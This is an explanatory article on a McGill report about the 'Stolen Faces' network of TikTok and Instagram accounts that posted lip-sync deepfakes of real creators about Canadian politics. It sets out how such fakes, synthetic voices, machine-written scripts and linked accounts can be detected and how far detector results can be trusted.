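# How the Stolen Faces deepfake network impersonated real Canadian and American creators

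## The report and the network it describes

The Stolen Faces network is a group of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that began posting fake political videos of real creators in August 2026. Creators, also called influencers, publish their own videos to an online following. Whoever ran the accounts copied creators' genuine footage, laid an AI voice over it and used software to redraw the speakers' lips, so that the creators seemed to be talking about tariffs, job losses or Alberta's place in Canada. Most of the videos were about Canada, and videos about its trade war with the United States drew 71% of the views.

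Researchers at McGill University in Montreal made the network public on 12 November 2026. Steel (2026) described it in *Stolen Faces*, written with Aengus Bridgman, Esli Chan, David Hobson, Sequoia Kim, Mathieu Lavigne, Manon Paquet and Chris Ross. McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published the report, which they wrote for the Media Ecosystem Observatory. The Observatory's own *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* (2025) describes it as an interdisciplinary initiative that studies online harms and digital threats to democracy. The Observatory also coordinates the Canadian Digital Media Research Network, a wider group of researchers. Bridgman was the Observatory's executive director in April 2025, according to McGill University's *Aengus Bridgman on the Rise of Deepfake Scams and Political Disinformation* (2025).

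*Stolen Faces* is an incident report from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. According to the centre's *Information Incidents* page, staff watch for events that could mislead the public and disrupt democracy, then assess what happened, what effect it had in Canada and what lessons follow. The centre had already published two such reports on inauthentic networks that year. The first, in April, described 20 YouTube channels, with nearly 40 million views, that pushed Albertans towards secession and even annexation by the United States. The second, *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026), came out in June and described 340 Facebook pages that published invented news in Canada, the United States, Britain and Europe to earn advertising money. *Stolen Faces* has eight authors, five of whom also worked on the Facebook report.

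The researchers therefore had recent experience to compare the new network with. They report that it differed from what they had seen before in that it had no visible way to make money, grew fast, stole creators' likenesses and kept to politics. They stopped collecting data on 4 November and published eight days later. The report is an early description of an incident that was still going on, and some of its numbers were out of date by publication.

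### Size and growth

Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, the researchers counted 257 TikTok accounts and 36 Instagram accounts in the network. Together these accounts posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million plays, or roughly 6,900 per video. TikTok accounted for 82% of the plays and Instagram for 18%, but Instagram accounts averaged more plays each, at about 110,000 compared with about 70,000 for TikTok accounts.

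*Stolen Faces* reports in its opening summary that the videos were "seen 22.1 million times". This figure counts plays, and a play is one counted start of a video. One person can add three plays to the total by watching the same clip three times or by watching three versions of it. The number of people who watched is unknown but must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

The growth figures are more striking than the totals. At the beginning three active accounts were posting two videos a day, and by the end 157 accounts were posting 108. Divide videos by accounts and the pace hardly changes, at about 0.7 videos per account per day in both cases. The operators grew the network by adding accounts; they did not work the existing ones harder. (The same division shows that "active" cannot mean posting every day, since 157 accounts shared 108 videos.)

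The network posted an average of about 36 videos a day over the 90 days, a third of its final rate, so many of the videos had been online for only days or weeks when counting stopped and had had little time to attract viewers.

Steel and colleagues call their counts a likely underestimate because the network was still posting and expanding when they stopped collecting data. All the accounts were still active on 11 November, the day before publication. TikTok later announced that it had taken down accounts associated with the network, as CTV News reported in *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026).

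The search method is another reason to treat 293 as a minimum. The researchers moved from account to account by following the same format, titles, captions and typing errors, so they would have missed any account that shared none of these. Any account they included by mistake would make the count too high, so the figure's accuracy depends on how reliably these features link the accounts.

### A trade war and four votes

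*Trump's trade war with Canada* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) traces the trade dispute to January 2025, when Donald Trump said on his first day back in the White House that he expected to put 25% tariffs (taxes on imports) on Canadian goods. After a 30-day pause, a narrower set of tariffs took effect in March 2025, and Canada retaliated with its own. Trump also suggested that Canada could become "the 51st state", which made the dispute about sovereignty as well as trade.

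The trade dispute between Canada and the United States intensified again in August 2026, just as the network was starting. On 19 August, CTV News reported in *Trump extends tariff deadline as Canada, U.S. attempt to hammer out deal* (2026) that Trump had given the negotiators three more days. The talks then collapsed when Canada walked away over last-minute terms, as Global News later reported in *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says* (2026). On 22 August, the United States imposed 50% tariffs on $20 billion of Canadian imports, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, promised to match them.

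By late October the two sides were negotiating again. *Canada-U.S. trade talks ‘moving quickly’ at political level ahead of midterms* (2026), a Global News report, cites sources who doubted a deal would come before the US midterms. In November the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said a deal was close. Canadians had been living with real deadlines for three months, some of which moved at short notice, so a viewer who heard of a new threat from Washington had no particular reason to find it odd.

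Quebec's provincial election on 5 October was one of four votes in the same period. The Parti Québécois, which wants Quebec to become a sovereign country, won enough seats to form a minority government. The Canadian Press' *Five takeways from Quebec election as Parti Québécois forms minority government* (2026) describes the result as opening the way to an eventual third referendum on sovereignty.

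Alberta, an oil-rich western province, voted on 19 October on ten questions, most of them about immigration and the constitution. On the tenth, which drew the most attention, voters chose between remaining a province of Canada and having the federal government begin the legal process for a binding referendum on separation, according to Liang's *Albertans have voted to remain in Canada* (2026). A separatist win would therefore have led to another vote, not directly to independence. Premier Danielle Smith opposed independence but called the referendum under pressure from separatists in her own party, according to ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026). In the preliminary count reported in CTV News' *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation* (2026), about 75% voted to remain and just under 25% voted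 for the binding referendum.

British Columbia voted next, on 24 October. David Eby, leader of the governing New Democratic Party, had called the election two years early. The Conservatives won a majority and Eby resigned as party leader, as The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. election latest* (2026). The last of the four votes was the US midterm election on 3 November. The researchers stopped collecting data the next day.

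The dates that *Stolen Faces* sets side by side are weak evidence of a plan on their own. An operator choosing a start date in early August could have known about the midterms, but probably not about a British Columbia election that was not due for two years. With a trade war running throughout, almost any three months of 2026 would have overlapped with something that divided Canadians. The subjects of the videos are a better guide to the operators' interests than the start date.

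### Terms

Several words recur in any discussion of the network, and people often use them loosely.

- A *deepfake* is video or audio that someone has altered or made with AI so that a real person seems to say or do what they did not. Example: a 2025 video in which Mark Carney appeared to announce new rules for cars, the subject of DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025).
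- A *lip-sync deepfake* keeps the real footage and redraws only the area of the mouth to match new speech. Example: the network turned a video about dating by the American creator Ashley Hetherington into one about Canadian job losses and tariffs.
- A *synthetic voice* is speech that software generates, whether or not it imitates anyone in particular. Example: the "AI voice over my video" that Cole Bennett, a creator who comments on Canadian and American politics, described to Serapio (2026), in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*.
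- An *AI avatar* is a speaker whom AI has generated entirely, with no real person's footage behind it. Example: Elyna, a stand-up comedian with 110,000 Instagram followers who does not exist, one of several avatars in Loupia (2026), in *Des comptes Instagram font réciter à leurs avatars IA érotisés des blagues*.
- *Inauthentic* means misleading about who is speaking or who runs the account. Example: accounts with likely links to China that posed as American voters before the midterms, a separate operation that the Associated Press covered in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as U.S. voters on X* (2026).
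- *Coordinated* means run together or from shared material, as opposed to independently. Example: the 340 Facebook pages that Lavigne and colleagues traced to a single commercial network.

Investigators can find the original of a deepfake's stolen face and play it next to the copy, but an avatar's invented face has no original. The Stolen Faces operators left this trail by putting invented words to real people's faces. Some of the avatars that Loupia describes do the reverse, reciting word for word the routines of real comedians such as Salima Passon of Marseille. Steel and colleagues present the lip-sync technique as typical of many of the network's videos, so there may be others that they could not match to a creator.

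"Inauthentic" describes the speaker and the account, but the word causes the most confusion because it sounds like a synonym for "false". An account that takes a creator's face without permission and makes it recite accurate unemployment figures is still inauthentic. A deepfake can also be openly labelled. The Carney video carried a label saying that AI had generated it, and it still drew millions of views. An account can mislead without AI, as when someone abroad posts as a voter in Ohio. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), a study of how common deepfakes were in that campaign, also separates research on whether accounts are genuine from research on faked content.

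The Stolen Faces accounts are accused of having been both coordinated and inauthentic, and each claim needs its own proof. Coordination is not an offence in itself. Volunteers for a political party who all post the same slogan on the same morning are coordinated, but they deceive nobody if they post under their own names.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Comparing a fake with the creator's original video can show whether someone altered the footage, and where in the picture. This is the most direct evidence in the case because anyone with both clips can repeat the comparison, but it cannot show who made the change.

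There is often no original to compare the sound and the scripts with, so the researchers used detectors, which are programs that estimate the probability that a machine produced a voice or a text. A high score for a script does not mean its contents are false, because many people use AI to write things that are true. To learn whether a story is false, someone has to check it against what governments and politicians did.

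The evidence that the accounts belong together is that they share captions and typing errors while presenting themselves as unrelated. From posting hours, language settings and places of registration, the researchers concluded that the operators were almost certainly outside North America. That falls short of attribution, which is a finding about who runs an operation. Follower data and comments give some idea of who was watching and whether they noticed anything wrong, though most people who watch a short video leave no comment. The labels on the posts and the later removals are evidence about TikTok and Instagram themselves.

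The operators' purpose is the hardest thing to establish. The researchers write, "We do not know what the network is for". They found no visible income and no name to attach to the accounts, so they could only infer a purpose from what the accounts did.

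## Comparing the fake videos with the originals

On 17 June 2026, Ashley Hetherington posted a four-minute TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. On 25 October, an Instagram account called Raven posted a video of what looked like the same woman in the same shot, now talking about Canada's job losses, US tariffs and Alberta's referendum. Steel and colleagues use this pair as their main example.

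Raven's Instagram reel lasts 200 seconds but uses only 21 seconds of footage of Hetherington. Whoever made it took the opening of her TikTok and played it alternately forwards and backwards, for about nine and a half passes. Each pass starts on the frame where the last one ended, so the picture never jumps. A patient viewer could still notice the loop, because every gesture is repeated in reverse and the whole cycle restarts about every 42 seconds.

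The operators added an AI voice to this footage and redrew Hetherington's lips to match it. The researchers show the original and the reel side by side and in sync, starting 92 seconds into the reel. If each pass lasts 21 seconds, the reel is then eight seconds into its fifth pass, which runs forwards like the original. Her head, hair and hands move identically in both videos, but her mouth and lower face move differently.

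Nobody who films herself twice will blink, sway and lift her hands at the same instants for 21 seconds, so the matching movements show that one video copies the other. The difference in the mouth shows that someone altered the copy. Hetherington's TikTok is almost certainly the original, because it is four months older and continues for more than three minutes past the point where the reel turns back.

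### What the correlations measure

Steel and colleagues also measured how closely the two pictures agree. A computer stores a digital image as a grid of pixels, each with a number for its brightness. To compare two frames, the researchers can pair the pixels at the same positions and calculate the correlation between their brightness values. This measures how well the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 when they do so perfectly, around 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one frame tends to be bright where the other is dark.

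Four pixels are enough to show how this works. Suppose that their brightness in the original is 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| Change to the copy | Brightness in the copy | Correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel brighter by 10 | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 1 |
| Each pair of neighbours averaged | 15, 15, 35, 35 | 0.89 |
| Each pair of neighbours swapped | 20, 10, 40, 30 | 0.6 |

In the last row, both sets of numbers average 25. Subtracting that average turns the original into −15, −5, 5, 15 and the copy into −5, −15, 15, 5. Multiplying the numbers in matching positions gives 75 each time, for a total of 300. Dividing that by 500, the largest total that numbers with this much spread could reach, gives 0.6.

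Correlation suits this comparison because a brightened copy still scores 1, as the first row shows.

Across the 21 seconds that the reel copies, the median correlation was 0.90 for Hetherington's hair and 0.84 for her eyes, but 0.61 for her mouth. These figures are not percentages of matching pixels. The mouth's correlation is still well above zero because the redrawn mouth is in the same place on the same face, in the same light. Two frames of one person saying different words would normally also correlate to some degree.

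The correlations for hair and eyes are below 1 even though nobody redrew them. Platforms compress uploaded videos to save space, which discards fine detail, and this footage probably went through compression on TikTok and again on Instagram. The averaging in the table crudely imitates that loss. It lowers the correlation by about a tenth without changing what the picture shows.

Compression is a poor explanation for the mouth's much lower score, because the hair and eyes come from the same frames and went through the same uploads. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because a mouth moves faster than hair. Compression tends to damage moving areas more, and if the two videos were misaligned by even one frame, the mouth's score would drop more. But the eyes also move and blink, and they scored 0.84, so these effects probably account for only part of the gap. Running the same measurement on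 a genuine repost of Hetherington's TikTok would show how much they contribute.

For this pair, the figures mostly confirm what anyone can see and hear. Measurement is more useful with a large collection, because software can compare thousands of pairs that nobody has time to watch.

### Six scripts for one clip

Between 23 and 30 October, the Instagram account @anasxpongofurrov43 posted six reels of another creator, Andrei Jikh. All six came from a single clip of him, and each had a different script. His head, eyes and shoulders move the same way in each reel, but his mouth moves differently.

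The scripts contradict one another. In the reel of 23 October, Jikh seems to say that Canada's economy is "collapsing even faster than previously thought", and the reel of 26 October is about a fall in property prices. But in another of the six, he appears to say that Canada is building a future beyond the United States. The contradictions alone would prove little, since people can change their minds in a week. The stronger evidence that the reels are fake is that he repeats exactly the same movements while delivering different scripts.

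Comparing the Jikh reels with each other can also expose fakes without the original clip. Jikh can have said only one thing while the camera was recording, so if six videos share his movements but contain six different speeches, at least five must be fake. The original is needed only to determine whether the sixth is also fake.

The operators stretched 21 seconds of footage of Hetherington to more than three minutes and made six videos from one clip of Jikh. They impersonated 226 people in total, according to Bruno Guglielminetti's French-language summary of the report in Mon Carnet (November 2026). If each of the network's 3,201 videos showed one of these people, the average would be about 14 videos per person. The average is lower if some of the videos showed faces that the researchers could not match to anyone.

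Cole Bennett told Serapio that followers sent him the latest fakes of himself in October, while he was posting about Alberta's referendum. It is unclear whether those videos came from any of the 293 accounts. Fakes of Bennett are in one way harder for viewers to spot than fakes of Hetherington. He comments on politics for a living, so a fake video of him discussing the referendum would seem in character. A regular viewer of Hetherington's dating videos would have wondered why she had taken up Canadian tariffs.

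### How lip-sync deepfakes work

Most of what a viewer sees in a lip-sync deepfake is real. *LoCC*, a paper on identifying these videos (Datta, Jia and Lyu, 2026), gives this as a main reason they are hard to detect. In the better-known face swap, a forger puts one person's face on another person's body. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the face swap as an attack on identity and the lip-sync fake as an attack on fact, since the lip-sync video shows the right person saying something they never said.

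Developers train lip-sync software on recordings of people talking to match mouth shapes to sounds. Given existing footage and a new soundtrack, the software generates a mouth to fit the sound in each frame and blends it into the lower face. In one common design, according to She and colleagues, the software takes the head position directly from the source footage. Other designs generate new head movements or take them from a different video. Raven's reel and the Jikh reels fit the first design because the heads move exactly as they did in the originals.

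The same technology has ordinary uses, such as matching an actor's lips to a dubbed translation, so developers have commercial reasons to make the results look natural. As they succeed, some of the old warning signs are disappearing. She and her colleagues report that newer software has largely removed the jitter that used to reveal fakes and keeps the lips closely matched to the sound.

### Signs of a fake when there is no original

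Viewers who don't know a video's source clip have to look for suspicious details in the video itself. An obvious one is an open mouth on a "p", "b" or "m", because nobody can pronounce those sounds without closing their lips. *PIA* (2025), a detection study by Datta, Lyu and two other researchers, reports that the lips in several generated videos didn't match the sounds, particularly where the mouth should have closed.

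This sign is getting weaker because developers train the software to keep lips and sound together. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (Zong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a detector for finer mismatches, which compares sound and mouth movement frame by frame and needs neither a transcript nor an original. It classified 94% of test videos correctly when its video input was limited to the mouth. With the whole face as input, the same design classified 56% correctly and barely separated real videos from fake ones. Raven's reel shows how that can happen, since most of the face is Hetherington's own and a program that examines all of it is processing mostly genuine footage.

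She and colleagues also looked at head movements. People nod and tilt their heads in time with what they are saying, but in a redrawn video the lips match the new script while the head movements still match the old one. Raven's reel should be an extreme case, because Hetherington's head movements match sentences about dating and run backwards for almost half of the reel.

The detector that She and colleagues built on this idea was right about 96% of the time, averaged over three collections of videos. Of the 15 existing detectors they tested on the same videos, the best averaged 89%, and five averaged between 45% and 55%, about the same as a coin toss. Without the head movements, the new detector's accuracy on one of the collections fell from 98% to 75%. It also does worse when speakers keep still, look down for long periods or cover part of their face.

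Two other approaches use the mouth's movement over time. Datta and colleagues trained a model on genuine footage to predict each frame of a mouth from the frames just before and after it. Its predictions are close for real speech but less accurate for generated speech. In *LADDER*, Chen and Xu (2026) tracked only the positions of 64 points around the lips, without using the picture or the sound. Of the five generators they tested, two moved the mouth more than real speakers did, two about as much and one about 31% less, but in all five the motion was too jerky for its size.

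Most of these results come from curated test collections, and videos on social media are harder to classify. Chen and Xu measured the effect of compression with AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. When they compressed the test videos more heavily, their own detector's AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.728, and that of the strongest rival they tested fell from 0.943 to 0.726. Compression also lowers pixel correlations, but an investigator who has both clips can still see and hear that the words have changed.

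Detectors can also be less reliable on fakes made with software they weren't trained on. The best version of Zong and colleagues' detector averaged about 96% on their main test, but it caught only 83% of fakes from a generator left out of its training. Investigators seldom know what software made a video they find on TikTok or Instagram.

The cutoff for calling a video fake is another weak point. Chen and Xu set theirs to wrongly flag 1% of genuine videos in the collection they had trained on. The same cutoff flagged between 15% and 26% of genuine videos in a second collection, and between 35% and 78% in a third, which covered seven languages. Adjusting the cutoff with 20 genuine videos from the new collection reduced the rate to 3.5% or less, but this requires footage already known to be real.

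Comparing a fake with its source clip avoids nearly all of these problems because it needs no training data or cutoff. When a source clip exists, the comparison is better evidence than any detector's score.

### What a match leaves open

To find the original clip, an investigator must recognise the face and then search the creator's past videos for the right few seconds. In Hetherington's case, these were 21 seconds from a four-month-old TikTok. Well-known creators are easier to recognise, so the count of 226 people may leave out some with small followings. If a creator has deleted the original, the investigator can only hope to find several fakes made from the same clip, as there were for Jikh.

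The fakes can disappear too, and after the removals that CTV News reported, anyone who wants to check videos from those TikTok accounts needs saved copies. Steel and colleagues write that the same technique "runs through the network", but their two opening examples, Raven's reel and the six Jikh reels, were all on Instagram. They do not show the technique on TikTok, where most of the accounts and plays were.

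A match also does not show that the creator objected. Lip-sync software has legitimate uses, and a creator could license footage for someone else to dub. It is hard to believe that Hetherington agreed to discuss Alberta's referendum on an account called Raven, but that judgement rests on the circumstances rather than on comparing the videos. Bennett himself denied saying what the videos showed him saying.

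Comparing the fake with Hetherington's TikTok can't show who made it, because anyone who could watch the TikTok could also have copied it. Two accounts that used the same clip of her might belong to strangers who happened to pick the same popular video. It would be stronger evidence of a connection if both posted the same altered version, with the same script and the same redrawn mouth, because two people working separately would be very unlikely to produce that by chance. Even then, one account could have copied the fake from the other.

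## Testing for synthetic voices and machine-written scripts

The researchers had no original voice or script to compare with Raven's reel, so they relied on detectors for both. Software classed the voice as synthetic in 94% of the videos and about 46% of the scripts as written entirely by machine, according to Guglielminetti's summary in Mon Carnet. In their key takeaways, Steel and colleagues refer only to "AI voices" and to scripts that are "often AI-written", without naming the detectors or giving the number of videos tested or the cutoff used.

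Those details matter because both percentages are based on a detector's results, some of which will be wrong. A detector can flag a real voice or a person's own writing as machine-made (a false positive), or miss something a machine made.

### How voice detectors work

Developers train a voice detector on thousands of recordings of real people and speech-generating software until it can tell them apart. As with video detectors, someone has to choose a cutoff, and a lower one catches more synthetic voices but also flags more real ones. Researchers often summarize this trade-off with the equal error rate, the error rate at the cutoff where the percentage of real voices wrongly flagged equals the percentage of synthetic voices missed.

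*Fake Speech Wild* (2025) comes closest to the conditions of this case, because its recordings come from social media. Its best detector had an average equal error rate of 3.54% across several test collections. The researchers had added noise and various kinds of compression to its training data, which also included speech from social media. A detector trained without these steps would probably do worse.

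The fake recordings were taken from accounts and videos that openly advertised AI narration, to make sure they were fake. Someone trying to pass as a real creator has more reason to pick a natural-sounding voice, so the detector might miss more voices in a network like this one.

Compression is a problem for voice detectors too, because it can remove the faint traces they depend on. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) tests this with detectors trained on 25,380 clean recordings, including fakes from six speech generators. The test set has 181,566 recordings, including fakes from 13 other generators, sent through seven combinations of compression and transmission channel. Detectors therefore have to handle unfamiliar generators and degraded sound at once, as they would with a video from TikTok.

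Compression can also cause a detector to mistake real speech for synthetic speech. Some newer compression methods use a neural network to rebuild the speech at the receiving end, which leaves traces similar to those of a speech generator. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector trained to treat these traces as signs of fake speech may flag an ordinary voice message.

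The choice of genuine speech used to test a detector also matters. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, point out that the real voices in most test collections have little variety and often come from clean recordings of people reading aloud. They tested more than 150 speech generators against nine types of genuine speech, because a single overall error rate can hide a weakness. For Stolen Faces, the best genuine speech to test would be the source clips. They contain the creators' real voices and have been through the same platforms as the fakes, so the share a detector flagged would be a relevant false-positive rate.

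### How text detectors work

A script gives a detector much less evidence than a recording does. One common method measures how predictable the words are. A language model, the kind of AI that writes text, assigns a probability to each possible next word, so an investigator can run a script through a model and see how probable each of its words was. *Perplexity* summarises these probabilities in a single number, which is lower when the text is more predictable. If a model gives each of four words a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If one of those probabilities drops to 1/32 and the others stay the same, the perplexity doubles to 4. Text from language models tends to have low perplexity because the models favour probable words.

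Another method is to train a classifier on examples of human and AI writing, as the makers of the commercial detector Pangram did. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) lists both approaches, along with watermarks, which are hidden patterns a developer builds into a model's output. A watermark helps only if the operators used a model that adds one.

People can write predictably too, especially in a second language. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English-proficiency essays by Chinese students. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-generated, while the seven rarely misclassified native speakers' writing. The network's operators were almost certainly outside North America, and if some of them wrote scripts in English as a second language, a detector might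 have mistaken their work for a machine's.

Some newer detectors mislabel human writing as AI-written far less often. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports tests of Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both very rarely labeled these essays "AI". But when the researchers also counted the detectors' "mixed" label as AI use, the false-positive rate rose somewhat for GPTZero and much more for Pangram.

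The words "entirely by machine" in the Stolen Faces result suggest that the researchers used a similar middle category. If so, 46% was the more cautious figure to report, and some of the other 54% may be scripts that a person and a machine wrote together. However, *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes how detectors struggle with a person's own writing after AI has lightly polished it, and may class it as fully generated.

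*Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from RAID, a standard test for text detectors, that show how much the cutoff matters. They give the percentage of human-written texts that each detector wrongly flagged at four cutoffs.

| Detector | Cutoff 0.25 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.75 | Cutoff 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RADAR | 7.48% | 3.48% | 2.17% | 1.23% |
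| Fast-DetectGPT | 47.3% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 1.7% |
| GLTR | 100% | 99.3% | 21% | 0.05% |

At a cutoff of 0.25, Fast-DetectGPT would have flagged about 47% of scripts even if people had written every one of them.

Binoculars has the best record in the table, but a detector that rarely flags human writing can still miss a lot of machine-written text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites results in which Binoculars had an AUC of only 0.55 on texts by the AI model Claude, barely better than chance, compared with at least 0.88 for several other models. The detection rate for the network's scripts therefore depends on which model wrote them. Rewording also hides many signs of machine writing, as *A Practical Synthesis of Detecting AI-Generated Textual, Visual, and Audio Content* (2025) notes, and some companies sell software for that purpose.

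False positives on recent writing are difficult to measure because researchers can seldom be sure that a person wrote it unaided. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 14.9% of original texts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, but some of the writers may have used AI. Any comparison with other creators' scripts from 2026 would have the same problem.

### Testing speech as text

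All of these tests used written documents, but the network's scripts reached the public as speech. The researchers would normally have to transcribe the videos first. Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026) transcribed 4,474 YouTube videos for *Slopaganda*, their report on the Alberta secession channels. Transcription software has to infer the punctuation and gets some words wrong.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) measured how far small edits to 60 Russian documents moved an index of their style. Replacing dashes or removing headings never moved it by more than five points. Adding spelling errors moved it by more than that in 5% of documents, correcting the punctuation in 10%, and shortening the text in 57%. Shortening reversed the verdicts of trained classifiers in only about 1.5% of cases. If the same holds for English, the loss of layout and punctuation in a transcript should matter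 less than the length of the script. At an ordinary speaking pace, a 200-second reel such as Raven's contains roughly 500 words, and a 20-second video about 50.

Misheard words may be a bigger problem. *Lost in Speech* (2026) compares how well software finds invented facts in articles and in transcripts of the same articles read aloud. The software mostly did worse on the transcripts, and for two of the models, the drop on the basic yes-or-no task grew with the number of transcription errors. Finding invented facts is a different task from spotting AI writing, so these results are only a rough guide. Synthetic voices also tend to speak clearly, which should limit transcription errors.

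Transcription even defeats the trick of replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet to fool text detectors. Nobody can hear the difference, so the transcript has ordinary letters.

### Correcting for the errors

Suppose a machine wrote 570 of 1,000 scripts and people wrote the other 430. A detector that catches 80% of machine-written scripts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones will flag 456 of the former and about four of the latter. That is about 460 scripts, or 46% of the total, when the true share is 57%.

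Anyone who knows the error rates can run this calculation backwards:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the scripts in the example, that gives (0.46 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 0.57. For the voices, a detection rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 5% would give (0.94 − 0.05) / (0.97 − 0.05), or about 0.97. **The error rates here and in the table below are invented for the example**, so none of the results is an estimate for the network.

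| Test | Flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 46% | 80% | 1% | 57% |
| Scripts | 46% | 95% | 15% | 39% |
| Scripts | 46% | 50% | 1% | 92% |
| Voices | 94% | 97% | 5% | 97% |
| Voices | 94% | 95% | 1% | 99% |
| Voices | 94% | 100% | 50% | 88% |

The estimated share of synthetic voices barely changes even if the detector wrongly flags half of all real voices. The flagged share lies between the false-positive rate and the detection rate. A detector that flagged 94% of the videos must therefore have detected at least 94% of the synthetic voices among them, unless it flags real voices more often than synthetic ones. Only an extraordinary number of false positives could put the true share far below 94%.

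The script result is much less certain. The detector flagged 46% of the scripts, which could happen whether it catches every machine-written script or misses half of them. "Often AI-written" is a fair description across most of that range, but the 46% does not measure how many scripts a machine wrote.

The result's accuracy also depends on how many videos the researchers tested. If they tested a random sample of 100 scripts, chance alone could easily move the result by ten percentage points in either direction. Testing all 3,201 videos would remove that source of error, leaving only the detector's mistakes.

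### Honest AI and dishonest humans

Many people use AI to write or speak without pretending to be anyone else. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, for example, AI probably wrote or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences, according to an estimate cited in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*. A voice test would flag the narration accounts in *Fake Speech Wild*, yet some of them have "AI" in their names. A creator who dislikes the sound of her own voice can also use a synthetic one without misrepresenting who she is.

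Deceptive accounts can also pass both tests. Five of the 20 YouTube channels that Ross and colleagues judged inauthentic used real people as presenters. One was a voice actor in Pennsylvania who claimed to have spoken to people in three towns in British Columbia, and a perfect voice detector would have correctly classed his voice as human. Michigan Public's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) covers an apparently AI-generated speaker who recited a real creator's words. A perfect text detector would have correctly classed that stolen script as human-written.

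A synthetic voice is stronger evidence of impersonation when it seems to come from a real person's mouth than when it narrates footage of a pipeline. If a real creator appears to be speaking and her lips match a synthetic voice, someone has replaced the sound and very probably altered her mouth movements. This inference doesn't require the source clip, so it also applies to videos whose originals nobody has found. If the 94% figure covers the whole network, it also provides evidence about the TikTok accounts, which the Hetherington and Jikh examples could not.

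Dubbing could again be an innocent explanation, but it is unlikely for a new English script on a stranger's account. Cole Bennett could only judge by ear that the voice he described to Serapio was AI, but a detector can check this.

The script test is less useful, because Raven's reel would be just as fake if a person had written the script. It mainly helps to explain how the network could produce so many videos. If every video were as long as Raven's, 108 videos a day would need about 54,000 words of script. The accounts reused some scripts, and many videos may have been shorter, but a language model would make that pace much easier to keep up.

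## Linking the accounts and judging them inauthentic

Reusing a script leaves a link between the accounts that post it. Steel and colleagues used links of this kind to get from individual fakes to a network of 293 accounts, following the same format, titles, captions and typing errors across TikTok and Instagram.

In a search like this, the investigator usually starts with an account that posts fakes, searches both platforms for the wording of its captions and looks through the accounts that come up. The investigator then searches for captions from each account that fits, and repeats the process until it turns up no new accounts. Two accounts can end up in the same network without sharing anything with each other, because each shares something with a third.

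In their introduction, Steel and colleagues list the four features without saying how many an account needed to have. This matters because some of the features are much stronger evidence than others. Format alone would be a poor test, since many people on TikTok film themselves talking to the camera about the news.

### Why a typing error counts for more than a topic

A shared feature is good evidence that accounts are linked if strangers seldom have it. Very few people would have made the same odd typing error, so it is stronger evidence than posting about tariffs, which thousands of people were doing in the autumn of 2026 because tariffs were in the news.

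Suppose that 100,000 accounts post about Canadian politics and 300 of them belong to one network. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Shared feature | Network accounts with it | Other accounts with it | Chance that an account with it is in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos about tariffs | 270 | 19,940 (1 in 5) | 1.3% |
| A common slip, such as "its" for "it's" | 100 | 4,985 (1 in 20) | 2% |
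| An unusual typing error | 100 | 10 (1 in 10,000) | 91% |

Collecting every account that mentioned tariffs would catch most of the network, but also nearly 20,000 unrelated accounts. Searching for the unusual error finds only a third of the network but almost no unrelated accounts. Finding the rest requires searching for more errors and captions, so the search takes several rounds.

The last row assumes that strangers make the error by chance. In practice, people copy whole captions, including the error. If 50 strangers had copied this caption, 160 accounts would have the error and the chance would fall from 91% to 63%. A second error in the same caption wouldn't help, because anyone who copied the caption would have copied both errors.

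A shared typing error shows that two captions have a common source, but not that one person posted both. Editors of medieval manuscripts have the same problem when two manuscripts contain the same strange mistake. The manuscripts probably descend from the same earlier copy, but different scribes may have written them.

### Reused scripts

The accounts also reused scripts, some of them lightly edited, according to Guglielminetti's summary. A shared long script is much better evidence of a link than a shared title like "Canada is in trouble", because two people won't independently write the same 500 words.

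Light edits do little to weaken that evidence, though they make the copies harder to find. One standard tool for finding them is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. For example, the invented titles "Canada just lost 40,000 jobs" and "Canada just lost 90,000 jobs" are each 28 characters long and differ in one character, so their similarity is 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96. In their report on the Alberta secession channels, Ross and colleagues grouped titles with a similarity of at least 0.90 when five or more channels had posted them.

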